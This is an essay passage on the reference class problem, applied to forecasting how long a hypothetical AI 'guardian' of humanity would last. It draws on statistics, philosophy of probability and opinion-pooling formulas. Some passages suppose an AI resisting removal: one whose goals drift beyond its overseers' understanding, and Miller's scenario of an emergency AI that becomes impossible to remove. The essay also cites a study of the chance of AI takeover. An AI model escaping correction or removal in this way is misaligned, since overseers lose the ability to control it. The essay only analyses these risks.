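The doubter starts with organisations, about 1 in 100 of which end each year. The defender replies that organisations fail because staff leave, owners sell and money runs out, none of which need happen to an AI that supplies itself. The defender can also cite organisations as evidence that a guardian could last, since an organisation can outlive everyone in it by keeping to written rules, as a few very old firms have done. The doubter may then object that the comparison is too generous to the guardian, because organisations have overseers who can understand what the organisation is doing.

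Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, supports this last point by arguing that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but its governors still have to testify before legislators, whose economists can judge the testimony, and politicians can replace them. If one check is weak, the others still work. Rost then considers an AI with limited authority, such as a mandate to monitor threats to human existence, but abilities far beyond those of any person or institution. People could no longer judge its explanations, its testimony or the effect of a penalty, so the checks would weaken together, even if the AI was trying to carry out its mandate.

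Rost writes about legitimate authority and gives no failure rates, but the argument is a strong reason not to apply the organisations' rate to a guardian. That rate comes from bodies with human supervisors, who sometimes corrected an organisation that had drifted from its purpose and sometimes shut one down. Without effective supervisors, a guardian's goals could drift further before anyone noticed, but people would also be less likely to shut it down by mistake or for political reasons. The first effect raises the failure rate and the second lowers it, so the true rate could be above or below 1 in 100.

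The doubter can also cite states, which end at a rate of about 1 in 200 a year. The defender answers that an empire's enemies were as clever as its rulers, whereas a guardian could spot a challenger while it was still weak. The comparison also helps the defender, because protecting people from attack is part of what states are for, and some have done it for centuries. The doubter replies that a state can lose a war or a province and recover, but a guardian may have to stop every engineered plague.

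The defender prefers to compare the guardian to a species, which can survive the loss of any one member and lasts about a million years. The doubter objects that species survive by changing, and that a guardian whose goals changed as freely as a lineage of mammals does would probably stop protecting people. The doubter can also point out that nearly all the species that have ever lived are extinct, and that even with a failure risk of 1 in a million per year, the guardian would probably not last a million years. The defender replies that this comparison underrates the guardian, because none of those species could see an asteroid coming or plan for an ice age.

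The defender's best comparison is with machines, since a guardian would run on them and its designer could add copies until the calculated failure rate fell to 1 in a billion. The doubter replies that nobody has observed such a rate, and that a storage system doesn't interpret instructions or have enemies. The doubter prefers the record of single hard drives, about 1 in 77 of which fail each year. The defender objects that this is like estimating a person's lifespan from a red blood cell's, because the guardian would replace its drives as they failed.

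Most of these replies are reasonable, so the dispute has no natural end. Each one depends on a belief about how a guardian would work, such as whether it has rivals or whether its goals can change. A commenter in *outside view as the main debiasing technique* argues that people need an inside-view model to put anything into a reference class. The defender and the doubter choose different classes because they have different models.

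### Does any class pass?

Yudkowsky's dissimilarity test gives a way to judge the four classes without knowing which side is right. It needs a measure of difference, since any two things are alike in some ways. For a failure rate, the differences that matter are those that affect how or how often something fails.

| Reference class | What its members have in common | How a guardian differs from all of them |
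|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Human staff, and overseers of similar ability | Its overseers could not follow its reasoning |
| States | Human rulers, and rivals of similar ability | It would be far more capable than people, and might have no rival |
| Species | Reproduction with variation, and no mandate to keep | It would copy itself exactly and have to keep its purpose |
| Redundant machines | Narrow tasks, and people to maintain them | It would act on its own judgement and maintain itself |

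No class fits the guardian as a whole. Species fit very poorly, even though the class is broad enough to include both beetles and whales. States would fit best if the guardian had rivals of comparable strength, because it would then be in the kind of contest that ends empires. But the contestants would be AIs, and the history of empires doesn't show how often one AI would overpower another. The redundant machine's failure rate is only a calculation, so that class has no past cases to compare with the guardian.

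Reference classes work better for narrower questions. If the guardian ran on today's hard drives in today's data centres, Backblaze's records would be a good guide to how many drives it would lose in its first few years, because its drives would be much like the ones in the records. Estimating how long the guardian itself would last is harder because it doesn't resemble the members of its proposed reference classes as closely.

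All four illustrative rates are therefore analogies by Yudkowsky's rule. Discarding them wouldn't show that a guardian is safe or unsafe. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that AI has changed the world so much that people should no longer rely on past rates of individual achievement. Even where that is true, it removes the old estimate without providing a new one. If the difference between an analogy and a reference class is a matter of degree, a poor match may still deserve some weight. Muehlhauser recommends saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because this prompts people to ask how much weight each comparison should have. For a guardian, that is a better question than which comparison is correct.

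### Precedents without a denominator

Some analogies can't supply even a rough failure rate. The economist James Miller described thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could go wrong and matched each with historical precedents that ended badly. One precedent is close to the guardian's case. In 1644, after rebels had captured Beijing, the Ming general Wu Sangui let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help defeat them. The Manchus then took the capital and ruled China. Miller warns that an AI invited in to deal with an emergency could likewise become impossible to remove. He also describes the East India Company, a trading firm that ended up governing much of India.

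These cases show that a powerful protector can betray its hosts and that a body with a narrow purpose can outgrow that purpose. They support Miller's stated aim of showing that fears about superintelligence follow patterns that have already occurred. But he chose them because they turned out badly, so they can't show how often such arrangements do. His list includes only some of the failures, and calculating a failure rate also requires the years survived by all such arrangements, including those that never failed.

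Suppose a historian finds 30 protectors who seized power from the people who had invited them in. These cases alone aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, which also depends on how many protectors there were and how long they served. If there were 60 in all, and they served ten years on average, the rate would be 30 failures in 600 years of service, or 1 in 20 a year. If there were 3,000, with the same average, it would be 1 in 1,000 a year.

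The missing cases are easy to find. Rost describes the Roman dictators, whom the Senate gave full authority in emergencies for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis within sixteen days and immediately resigned. A defender could list only people like Cincinnatus, but that list would be as one-sided as Miller's.

Both sides can use the same precedent. Miller uses Hernán Cortés's defeat of the Aztec Empire with a small force to show how a more capable newcomer can take over. A defender might cite this as evidence that a guardian could overpower any threat. A doubter would reply that the Aztecs were in charge when Cortés arrived, so a guardian already in power would be in their position, not his.

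## Rules for picking a single reference class

Philosophers and statisticians have proposed rules for choosing a reference class, so that neither side of a dispute can just pick the one it likes. The rules work well for patients, ball games and houses, where the outcomes of many similar cases are already known, but there are no such cases for a guardian AI.

### The narrowest class

Most of the other rules still start from Reichenbach's, which is that a forecaster should use the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled". Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, illustrate the rule with Eric, a patient with jaundice. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and the doctor knows nothing else about Eric, the doctor should put his chance of hepatitis at 80%. But if the doctor learns that Eric is three days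 old, the doctor should instead use the figures for newborns with jaundice, very few of whom have hepatitis.

Narrowing a reference class has to stop somewhere. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a life insurer estimating whether a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No one else is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and it can choose them in many ways.

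The narrowest class containing a guardian is the class of guardians, which is empty. A forecaster can widen it by dropping the requirement that the protector be an AI, which gives the class of states and other human institutions that protect people. Dropping the protective role and keeping the hardware instead gives the class of machines. Neither class contains the other, so Reichenbach's rule doesn't resolve the original disagreement over which to use.

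Roth and Tolbert discuss a puzzle with the same structure. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 10% if we class him with the Scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule eliminates the 99%, because both smaller groups fall within the crowd, but it doesn't settle which of the other two figures to use.

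The answer follows from these particular numbers. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer was both, and that has to be Alfred. A forecaster can sometimes use the overlap between classes in this way, but only with a count that covers all of them. We have no such count to connect the records of states and machines through something that is both.

### Ranges instead of single figures

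The philosopher Henry Kyburg extended Reichenbach's rule to deal with conflicts. In *Objective Probability*, Kyburg (2013) concedes that the simple version gives no probability when two classes disagree and neither is known to contain the other. To address this, he gives each class a range rather than a single figure. If neither range lies inside the other, the classes disagree, and he uses the narrower class, provided that the other class contains it. If one range lies inside the other, he uses the tighter range.

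*Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) applies these rules to the New York Mets baseball team. Suppose the Mets win between 30% and 50% of their home games, and the next game is a home game in which Dwight Gooden will pitch and Keith Hernandez will bat. If nobody has figures for games with all three features, the range for that narrow class is 0% to 100%, and the forecaster should use the range for home games. If the range for the narrow class is 10% to 60% and the range for home games is 40% to 80%, the two disagree, and the forecaster should use the narrow class. But if the forecaster has only a range of 40% to 80% for home games and 30% to 70% for Hernandez's games, neither class contains the other. The forecaster can then use neither and has to find another class, which usually supports only a weaker conclusion.

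Companies fail at annual rates of 1 in 215 to 1 in 17, depending on what counts as a death, empires at about 1 in 300 to 1 in 220, and mammal species at around 1 in a million. None of these ranges lies inside another, and none of the classes contains another, so Kyburg's rules exclude all three as reference classes for a guardian. The rules allow a broad class that includes companies, empires and species. Its average rate must lie between 1 in a million and 1 in 17, a range that contains the other three and so conflicts with none of them. At rates in that range, a guardian's chance of surviving a million years is anywhere from practically nil to 37%.

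This range accurately describes the disagreement, but it doesn't choose a class. Finding more classes that a guardian belongs to wouldn't help, because each new conflict can only widen the range. Kyburg guarantees that every statement has a probability, but that probability may be the whole range from 0 to 1, which is uninformative.

Ranges also show that a closely matching reference class can give a less precise estimate than a broader one. If three organisations had each operated for ten years under AI management without failing, they would resemble a guardian more closely than ordinary companies do. But their thirty combined years without a failure would be compatible with any annual failure rate from zero to about 10%. That range contains the one for companies in general, so under Kyburg's rules the forecaster would go back to using ordinary companies. Precision improves only with the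 square root of the number of cases, so halving the width of a range takes roughly four times as many.

The switch from one class to another can also be abrupt. In Loui's baseball example, a range of 10% to 79% for the narrow class would take precedence over the range of 40% to 80% for home games. If the narrow class's range were 10% to 80% instead, it would contain the range for home games, and the forecast would switch to 40% to 80% even though the evidence had barely changed.

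Kyburg has a good reply to the objection that a unique guardian can't have a probability of failing. Every coin toss is unique too, because it happens at its own time and place. People can repeat a toss only in the relevant respects. They have learned from experience which respects those are, but forecasters lack that experience with guardians.

### Features that change the rate

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, tried to say exactly which respects are relevant. He called a class homogeneous if dividing it further would not change the probability of the outcome. Companies are close to homogeneous with respect to age, since old and young ones die at much the same rate, so there is no point in dividing them by age. People's death rates differ greatly with age, so an insurer needs to take their ages into account.

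Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, adds to Reichenbach's rule the condition that a class should be narrowed only by relevant features. The colour of a traffic light, unlike the colour of the car ahead, is relevant to whether it is safe to cross a junction. Franklin also discusses Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried through New York's Kennedy airport on seven earlier trips. The estimate was based on Nigerian smugglers caught at that airport in the same period. Shonubi worked as a bridge toll collector, but nobody thought other toll collectors would be informative.

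The condition rules out silly classes, but those are rarely the ones in dispute. Cheng (2009) observes in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* that lawyers know a jury would laugh at a class such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, so they offer plausible classes that happen to support their clients. The classes proposed for a guardian AI are plausible in the same way.

Franklin measures relevance by correlation, which may not be strict enough for a guardian. Suppose companies with grand headquarters last longer because only rich companies build them. An investor could use this to predict which companies will survive, but a grand headquarters wouldn't make a guardian any safer. When a designer can give a new system almost any feature, the forecaster needs to know which features lower the failure rate rather than just correlate with a lower one.

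Salmon's standard is also impossible to check. As Roth and Tolbert point out, it covers every possible way of dividing a class, and no finite set of data can test them all. Taken literally, the standard may not leave a useful probability either. Kyburg notes that someone who knew a coin's momentum, its height above the surface and a few other quantities could presumably predict how it would land. Dividing tosses by those quantities would separate the ones that land heads from the ones that land tails, so the probability of heads in each class would be 100% or 0% instead of 50%.

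A guardian's most important feature is probably its superhuman ability. Nothing in the records has had that ability, so nobody can compare failure rates with and without it.

Franklin recommends using the class defined by all the relevant features together, but admits that it may be too small or empty. He illustrates this problem with an old puzzle about Jones, a Texan philosopher. If 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers, how likely is Jones to be a millionaire? Franklin calls the problem "unsolved" and says that when estimates conflict this badly, any combination of them is unreliable. People may have to argue about whether being Texan or being a philosopher matters more to wealth, but they can at least draw on plenty of other evidence about how people get rich.

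### Scoring the classes

Cheng proposed using statistics to choose the reference class. He argued that this is the same problem as choosing how complicated a statistical model should be. To predict students' grades from the hours they study, for example, a statistician might fit a straight line, a gentle curve or a wild curve that passes close to every point. The straight line may miss a real pattern. The wild curve follows accidents in the data, a mistake called overfitting, and will do badly on new students. Similarly, a very broad reference class may miss a real pattern, while a very narrow one may overfit.

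Cheng's full proposal uses scores such as the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which balances fit against complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of quantities estimated from the data, and L is the probability of the observed outcomes under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. Each extra quantity adds 2 to the score, so it is worth including only if the better fit lowers the score by more than 2.

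Suppose an analyst wants to know whether family firms need their own reference class. In one year, 4 of 100 family firms and 8 of 100 other firms fail. The analyst can use a single failure rate of 6% for all the firms or separate rates of 4% and 8%. The table gives the scores for these invented figures and for a sample ten times as large with the same rates.

| Sample | AIC with one rate | AIC with separate rates | Better model |
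|---|---|---|---|
| 100 firms of each kind | 92.8 | 93.3 | One rate |
| 1,000 firms of each kind | 909.9 | 897.4 | Separate rates |

The score favours keeping the two kinds of firm together in the small sample, where the difference between them could easily be luck, and dividing them in the large one. This improves on a lawyer's intuition and gives a reason for the trade-off that Kyburg handled with ranges.

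Cheng says a court only has to decide which side's class is better, not find the best possible class, which nobody knows how to do. Franklin thinks the method is workable but disputes its emphasis on simplicity, because some very complicated models predict well. He describes an alternative called cross-validation, in which a statistician leaves out one case, fits the model to the rest and checks how well it predicts the omitted case.

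AIC and cross-validation both need outcomes from cases like the one in question. An analyst could put companies, empires and species into one table, and AIC would overwhelmingly favour giving each class its own failure rate. That would confirm that the classes differ, but not show which rate applies to a guardian. Cross-validation has the same limitation. Leaving out a company tests how well the other companies predict its outcome, but the data contain no guardians on which to run the same test.

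### Other meanings of probability

All these rules start from frequencies in classes, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the other main accounts of probability also face versions of the reference class problem, unless they avoid it by giving no guidance.

The classical account divides probability equally among the possible cases. If there are two cases, that a guardian lasts a million years or that it fails, its chance of lasting is one half. That chance falls to a quarter if we split failure into breakdown, changed goals and defeat.

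On the logical account, probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. Bacchus and colleagues' own method, which follows this account, treats all possible worlds as equally likely, discards those that conflict with what the agent knows, and counts how many of the rest make the conclusion true. It agrees with Reichenbach's rule in simple cases and also works in some cases where that rule fails. But the possible worlds are defined in the agent's vocabulary, so the choice of categories can affect the count.

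The propensity account treats probability as a physical tendency, like a die's tendency to land on six about one time in six. A forecaster still has to specify which set-up has the tendency. A guardian with rivals is a different set-up from one without them, and the forecaster may not know which will exist.

On the subjective account, probabilities are degrees of belief. If these beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, a person can put a guardian's yearly failure rate at 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion without being mistaken. Hájek objected that such permissive accounts don't explain why anyone should act on a probability. A stricter version could require beliefs to match known frequencies, but people would still have to decide which frequencies to use.

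Hájek proposed treating conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as basic. On this view, it makes no sense to ask for the probability that John Smith will live to 61 without giving a condition, just as it makes no sense to ask how far away Paris is without saying from where. We can ask for the probability that he will live to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. The figures for a guardian then no longer contradict each other, because the rate can be 1 in 100 given that it is an organisation and 1 in a million given that it is a species.

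That addresses which probability is the true one. Hájek conceded that the practical problem remains, because people deciding whether to build a guardian still need to know which condition to rely on. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, adds that stating the condition may not determine a single number, since two mortality tables can give different figures for the same group. The rate for companies likewise depends on whether a merger counts as a death.

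### Many predictions and one

Statistical methods are much more useful to someone who makes thousands of predictions. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital with two models that estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted. Both models fit the data equally well in every group the hospital has checked, but they often disagree about individual patients. The hospital can use these disagreements to improve the models.

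The hospital starts by collecting the patients for whom model A gives a clearly higher figure than model B. Suppose A's predictions for this group average 30%, B's average 20%, and 28% of the patients return. B is 8 points too low, so the hospital raises B's predictions for the group. Whatever the outcome, at least one model would have been wrong by at least half the gap. The hospital then does the same wherever the models still disagree. Every correction reduces a model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. By then the models nearly agree.

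In one of Roth and Tolbert's examples, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two fairly good models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of predictions. They conclude that two equally well-supported models can't keep disagreeing about a large share of a population when data are plentiful. They also say clearly that this doesn't solve the problem for one individual.

With a guardian, the models disagree about a group with only one member, and nobody knows its outcome. The tolerance is also far too coarse. Annual failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion are only one percentage point apart, so by that example's standard, the organisation and the redundant machine count as agreeing. All else being equal, making the tolerance ten times finer takes about 3,000 times as many cases. The method could help with parts of a guardian that exist in large numbers, such as its hard drives,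 but it couldn't settle a disagreement about whether the guardian's goals will change.

Höltgen goes further in a September 2026 paper, writing that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone selects features of a situation and applies a procedure that turns them into a number, and there is no true probability behind that number. A method is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that its predictions for a set of events add up to the number of events that happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 60 of them. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so people should choose one that is likely to be calibrated on the set they care about.

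Höltgen applies this to the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks Jolie was right to regard it as her own risk, so long as she understood that it depended on a model and that other doctors might have grouped patients differently.

This is convincing for an insurer, whose customers are the set it cares about, but a guardian's builders have no such set. They could look for a method calibrated on engineers' reliability claims for new systems, or on forecasts of how long governments will last. Either would be sensible, but choosing between them still requires choosing a reference class.

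Höltgen accepts that single predictions are harder. When people make only a few serious decisions, such as how to treat a cancer, they can't expect the predictions for so small a set to be calibrated. A method's past success still gives some reason to trust its next prediction, because a bad method seldom looks good on a large sample. If a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average across a population, fewer than 1 in 250 samples of 500 cases will show an error smaller than 0.05. But this supports trusting the method only for cases from the same population, and no one has tested a method on a population that includes guardian AIs.

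The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can calculate from uncertainty, where they can't give reliable odds. Höltgen interprets this uncertainty as the lack of a trusted prediction method, which fairly describes the situation with a guardian AI. For rare, high-stakes decisions, Höltgen suggests that it may make sense to be more risk-averse than usual. That advice doesn't provide a failure rate. A doubter would take it as a reason not to depend on a guardian, while a defender who expects a catastrophe without one would take it as a reason to build it.

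## Formulas for combining several reference classes

If no rule can pick one reference class for a guardian, a forecaster can give each class a weight, meaning a share of belief, and combine the classes' estimates, which statisticians call pooling. The several formulas for pooling usually give similar answers when the estimates are close together, but the estimates for a guardian are not.

The example below uses the four rounded failure rates from earlier, with weights that add up to 1. The weights are invented, so the results illustrate the formulas and are not a forecast. The last column gives the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

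| Reference class | Weight | Annual failure rate | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Odds of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 0.0045% | 1 to 22,000 |
| States | 0.3 | 1 in 200 | 0.67% | 1 to 147 |
| Species | 0.15 | 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 |
| Redundant machine | 0.05 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 1 million to 1 |

### Four answers from the same figures

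The most obvious method is to average the annual rates, multiplying each by its weight and adding the results:

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.005 + 0.15 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.000000001 ≈ 0.0065.

That is about 1 in 154 a year. Over 1,000 years the survival probability is exp(−6.5), or about 0.15%.

Alternatively, a forecaster can work out the survival probability for each class and average those:

0.5 × 0.000045 + 0.3 × 0.0067 + 0.15 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.999999 ≈ 0.20.

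The answer is now about 20%.

Some forecasters prefer a geometric mean when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. It multiplies the numbers instead of adding them, so the geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10. To include the weights, the forecaster raises each rate to the power of its weight:

0.01^0.5 × 0.005^0.3 × 0.000001^0.15 × 0.000000001^0.05 ≈ 0.00091.

At that rate, about 1 in 1,100 a year, the guardian has a 40% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

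The same operation on the odds of survival gives

(1/22,000)^0.5 × (1/147)^0.3 × 1,000^0.15 × 1,000,000^0.05 ≈ 0.0085.

Odds of 0.0085 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.8%.

| What the forecaster combines | Method | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Annual failure rates | Average | 0.15% |
| Odds of lasting 1,000 years | Geometric mean | 0.8% |
| Chances of lasting 1,000 years | Average | 20% |
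| Annual failure rates | Geometric mean | 40% |

The highest answer is more than 250 times the lowest, although the rates and weights are the same throughout.

### What the forecaster is assuming

Averaging survival probabilities is correct if one class has the right rate for the whole period and the forecaster doesn't know which. For example, if 500 of 1,000 guardians fail at the rate of organisations, 300 at the rate of states, 150 at the rate of species and 50 at the machine's rate, then after 1,000 years about two of the 800 with the organisation or state rate are still running, along with nearly all of the other 200. That makes roughly 202 survivors, which is the 20% obtained by averaging.

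Now suppose that every guardian draws a new rate from the same four each January. None stays durable, because each spends about half its years with the failure rate of an organisation. Only one or two of the 1,000 last to the end, which matches the 0.15% obtained by averaging the annual rates. Under both methods, six or seven guardians fail in the first year. Their later results differ because, when rates are fixed, the fragile guardians fail early and the durable ones remain. Over a million years, this effect becomes overwhelming.

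The geometric mean of the rates is suitable when there is one true rate and each class gives a rough estimate of it, because an estimate ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. But the combined rate of 1 in 1,100 is far from all four of the original rates, and the calculation treats it as if it were known exactly. The geometric mean is also sensitive to exaggerated claims of reliability. If the designer claimed a failure rate of 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in a billion, the survival probability would rise from 40% to 52%, while the average of the survival probabilities would stay at 20%. If the designer claimed that the machine could never fail, the combined failure rate would be zero, however little weight the forecaster gave the claim.

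When the forecaster pools odds, the result depends on the period they cover. Organisations have half the weight and a tiny chance of lasting 1,000 years, so pooling the 1,000-year odds reduces the guardian's estimated chance of lasting that long to 0.8%. Pooling the odds of failing in a single year and then projecting forward gives 40%, because annual odds this small are almost the same as annual rates. The two estimates differ only in whether the forecaster pools before or after projecting.

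The classes may also be compatible, with each covering a different kind of failure. Organisations might be the right guide to the risk that the guardian's goals change, states to the risk that it is defeated, and machines to the risk that it breaks down. The forecaster should then add the three rates without weighting them, which gives 1.5% a year and about a 1 in 3 million chance of lasting 1,000 years.

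### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Averaging probabilities is called linear pooling. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With two outcomes, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) compares the properties of the two methods.

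If every source gives an event the same probability, such as 30%, linear pooling gives that probability too. It also uses only the sources' probabilities for the event in question, not for other events. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that linear pooling is the only method with both of these properties.

The main disadvantage of linear pooling, which averages opinions with fixed weights, is that the result generally depends on whether people update on the same news before or after their opinions are averaged. Logarithmic pooling gives the same answer in either order, so the group updates like a single person using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence.

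Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this is always an advantage. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert judges of a racehorse called Sugar. Daniel thinks she probably won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks she probably lost. When the newspaper reports that she won, Daniel's opinion should get more weight. If he had put the chance at 80% and Fang at 20%, their weights should move from 50–50 to 80–20. With the weights adjusted, linear pooling gives the same answer whether the opinions are pooled before or after they are updated on the news. A guardian's survival would similarly shift weight towards the classes that had made survival likely.

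Elkin and Pettigrew are more troubled that linear pooling can make events dependent when every source considers them independent, since a group with such opinions may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Pooling creates this kind of dependence in the guardian example. Within each class, surviving one century doesn't change the chance of surviving the next. In the pool, the chance of surviving the first century is 57%, and the chance of surviving the second, given the first, is 67%. This seems right for a guardian, because surviving a century is some evidence that it is less fragile than an organisation. Logarithmic pooling doesn't reliably preserve this kind of independence either.

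Logarithmic pooling also depends on how the forecaster divides the outcomes. Two weather forecasters in *Opinion Pooling* both put the chance of a dry day at 50%, but they disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling their probabilities for "rain" and "no rain" keeps the chance of a dry day at 50%, but pooling their probabilities for "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain" raises it to 52%.

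The effect can be larger for a guardian. Suppose two advisers both put its chance of survival at 50%. One gives a 40% chance that it breaks down and a 10% chance that a rival defeats it, and the other reverses those two figures. The geometric means are 0.5 for survival and 0.2 for each kind of failure. They add up to 0.9, so rescaling raises the chance of survival to 56%, only because the advisers disagree about how the guardian would fail.

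No formula for combining opinions has all the attractive properties. If a formula returns the shared opinion when everyone agrees, depends only on the probabilities people give the event in question, and gives the same answer whether people pool their opinions before or after learning new evidence, then it always returns one particular person's opinion.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

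The practical argument for pooling odds is that differences between very small probabilities barely change an average. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of an accident at 10%, while an engineer who has inspected the equipment puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the engineer had said 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1% in the first case and 0.3% in the second, so the engineer's extra confidence affects the result.

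The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that taking the geometric mean of the odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event a 50% chance and the others 25% each. The method then gives each event a probability of about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone also asked about the other two. The post recommends averaging the probabilities when one expert or model is roughly right and nobody knows which.

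Several commenters replied that the choice should depend on accuracy, and that pooling the odds has usually been more accurate than averaging the probabilities on the forecasting site Metaculus. One of them built a simulation in which experts saw the same developing situation at different times. Those who looked later knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts, so a method that gave extreme forecasts more influence did better.

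This is good evidence about forecasters, but it doesn't carry over easily to reference classes. People on a forecasting site try to use everything they know, and an extreme forecast may reflect something the others missed. The machine's rate of 1 in a billion is extreme only because its designer assumed that the copies fail independently, not because anyone learned something about guardians.

Two examples from the comments show why the estimates alone don't determine how to combine them. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which is far too high and would make the ticket look like a bargain. Now suppose ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up, finds that every variant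 of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and says 1 in 10. The tenth person is right, even though the ten estimates are the same as in the lottery example.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, explain when logarithmic pooling recovers what different people know. Suppose two people start with the same beliefs and each toss the same coin 100 times. One gets 70 heads, the other gets 30, and each forms an opinion about the coin's bias. Averaging their opinions produces two peaks, near 70% and 30%. Logarithmic pooling produces a single peak at 50%, as it should, since together they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses. But it understates how much they know, because the pooled opinion is the same as one person would reach after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses.

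If the tosses had come from two different coins, and someone was about to pick one of the two at random, the two peaks would be correct. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% either way, but ten heads in a row is about ten times as likely with a random choice between the two coins as with the single coin. A forecast for a guardian is like the two-coin case. Organisations and species fail at different rates, so their records are not two samples from one source, and the forecaster doesn't know which of them a guardian would resemble.

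### A dispute about AI risk

The health economist Bates faced this problem in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay on the chance that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Bates used a model in which the catastrophe requires six events, and asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%.

Bates thought this figure hid the disagreement among the respondents, and therefore simulated 5,000 forecasts, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps. The total risk is the product of the six answers, so a single answer of 10% cuts it by a factor of ten, while even an answer of 100% can't raise it. About half of the simulated forecasts came out below 3%, and a few came out above 50%. Their average was about 9.6%, but the geometric mean of their odds was only 1.6%, which Bates used as the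 headline figure.

Critics objected to treating the 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. The essay's own results gave a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, so 1.6% is too low if the 5,000 results represent worlds we might be living in.

The same check works on the guardian example. If a weight is the probability that a class has the right rate, there is a 20% chance that the guardian is as durable as a species or a machine, in which case it almost certainly lasts 1,000 years. There is an 80% chance that it is as fragile as an organisation or a state, in which case it almost certainly fails. Its overall chance of survival must therefore be about 20%, which rules out both 0.8% and 40%. Only the average of the survival probabilities fits this meaning of the weights, so using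 another formula requires a different interpretation of them.

Bates gave less weight to the headline figure than the critics did, and mainly wanted people to look at the whole spread of results. Bates recommended preparing separate strategies for a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and spending more on finding out which we live in. An average may not match any actual case, just as nobody has the average 1.97 legs. The guardian's 20% is such an average, since every class in the example gives a chance either below 1% or above 99%.

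The essay's method also works badly if the six answers are related, as Bates acknowledged. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to make safe may also think it will be easy to contain. Keeping each respondent's six answers together, instead of mixing them with other people's, raises the average risk from 9.6% to about 17%. Estimating a guardian's chances of breakdown, changed goals and defeat separately would present the same problem, because a designer who underestimates one has probably underestimated the others.

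### Drawing the rate from a population

Reliability engineers often have to estimate the failure rate of equipment that has hardly been used. In 1983 Stanley Kaplan described a two-stage procedure for doing this in nuclear power plants. The engineer first uses the records of similar equipment at other plants to estimate how much the failure rate varies from plant to plant. The engineer then treats the new plant's rate as a random draw from that population, and revises the estimate as the plant builds up its own record. Statisticians call this a hierarchical Bayesian method because it has one level for the individual rates and another for the population they come from.

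For example, suppose the records from other plants suggest a rate of 2% a year for a certain kind of pump, and that they are worth as much as 100 years of experience with the new plant's own pumps. That is equivalent to 2 failures in 100 years. If the new plant's pumps then fail 3 times in 50 pump-years, its own record suggests a rate of 6%. In a common version of the method, the combined estimate is

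(2 + 3) / (100 + 50) = 3.3% a year.

The more the other plants differ from each other, the less their records count and the faster the new plant's own record takes over.

A guardian that doesn't exist has no record of its own, so the estimate depends entirely on the population. One way to describe that population is to fit a bell curve to the logarithms of the four rates, using the same weights. The curve is centered on 1 in 1,100 a year, with a standard deviation of almost two orders of magnitude. Averaging survival over the curve gives a 46% chance of lasting 1,000 years, more than twice the 20% from the four classes alone. The result is higher because the curve gives weight to rates between 1 in 200 and 1 in a million, such as 1 in 10,000, that none of the four classes has.

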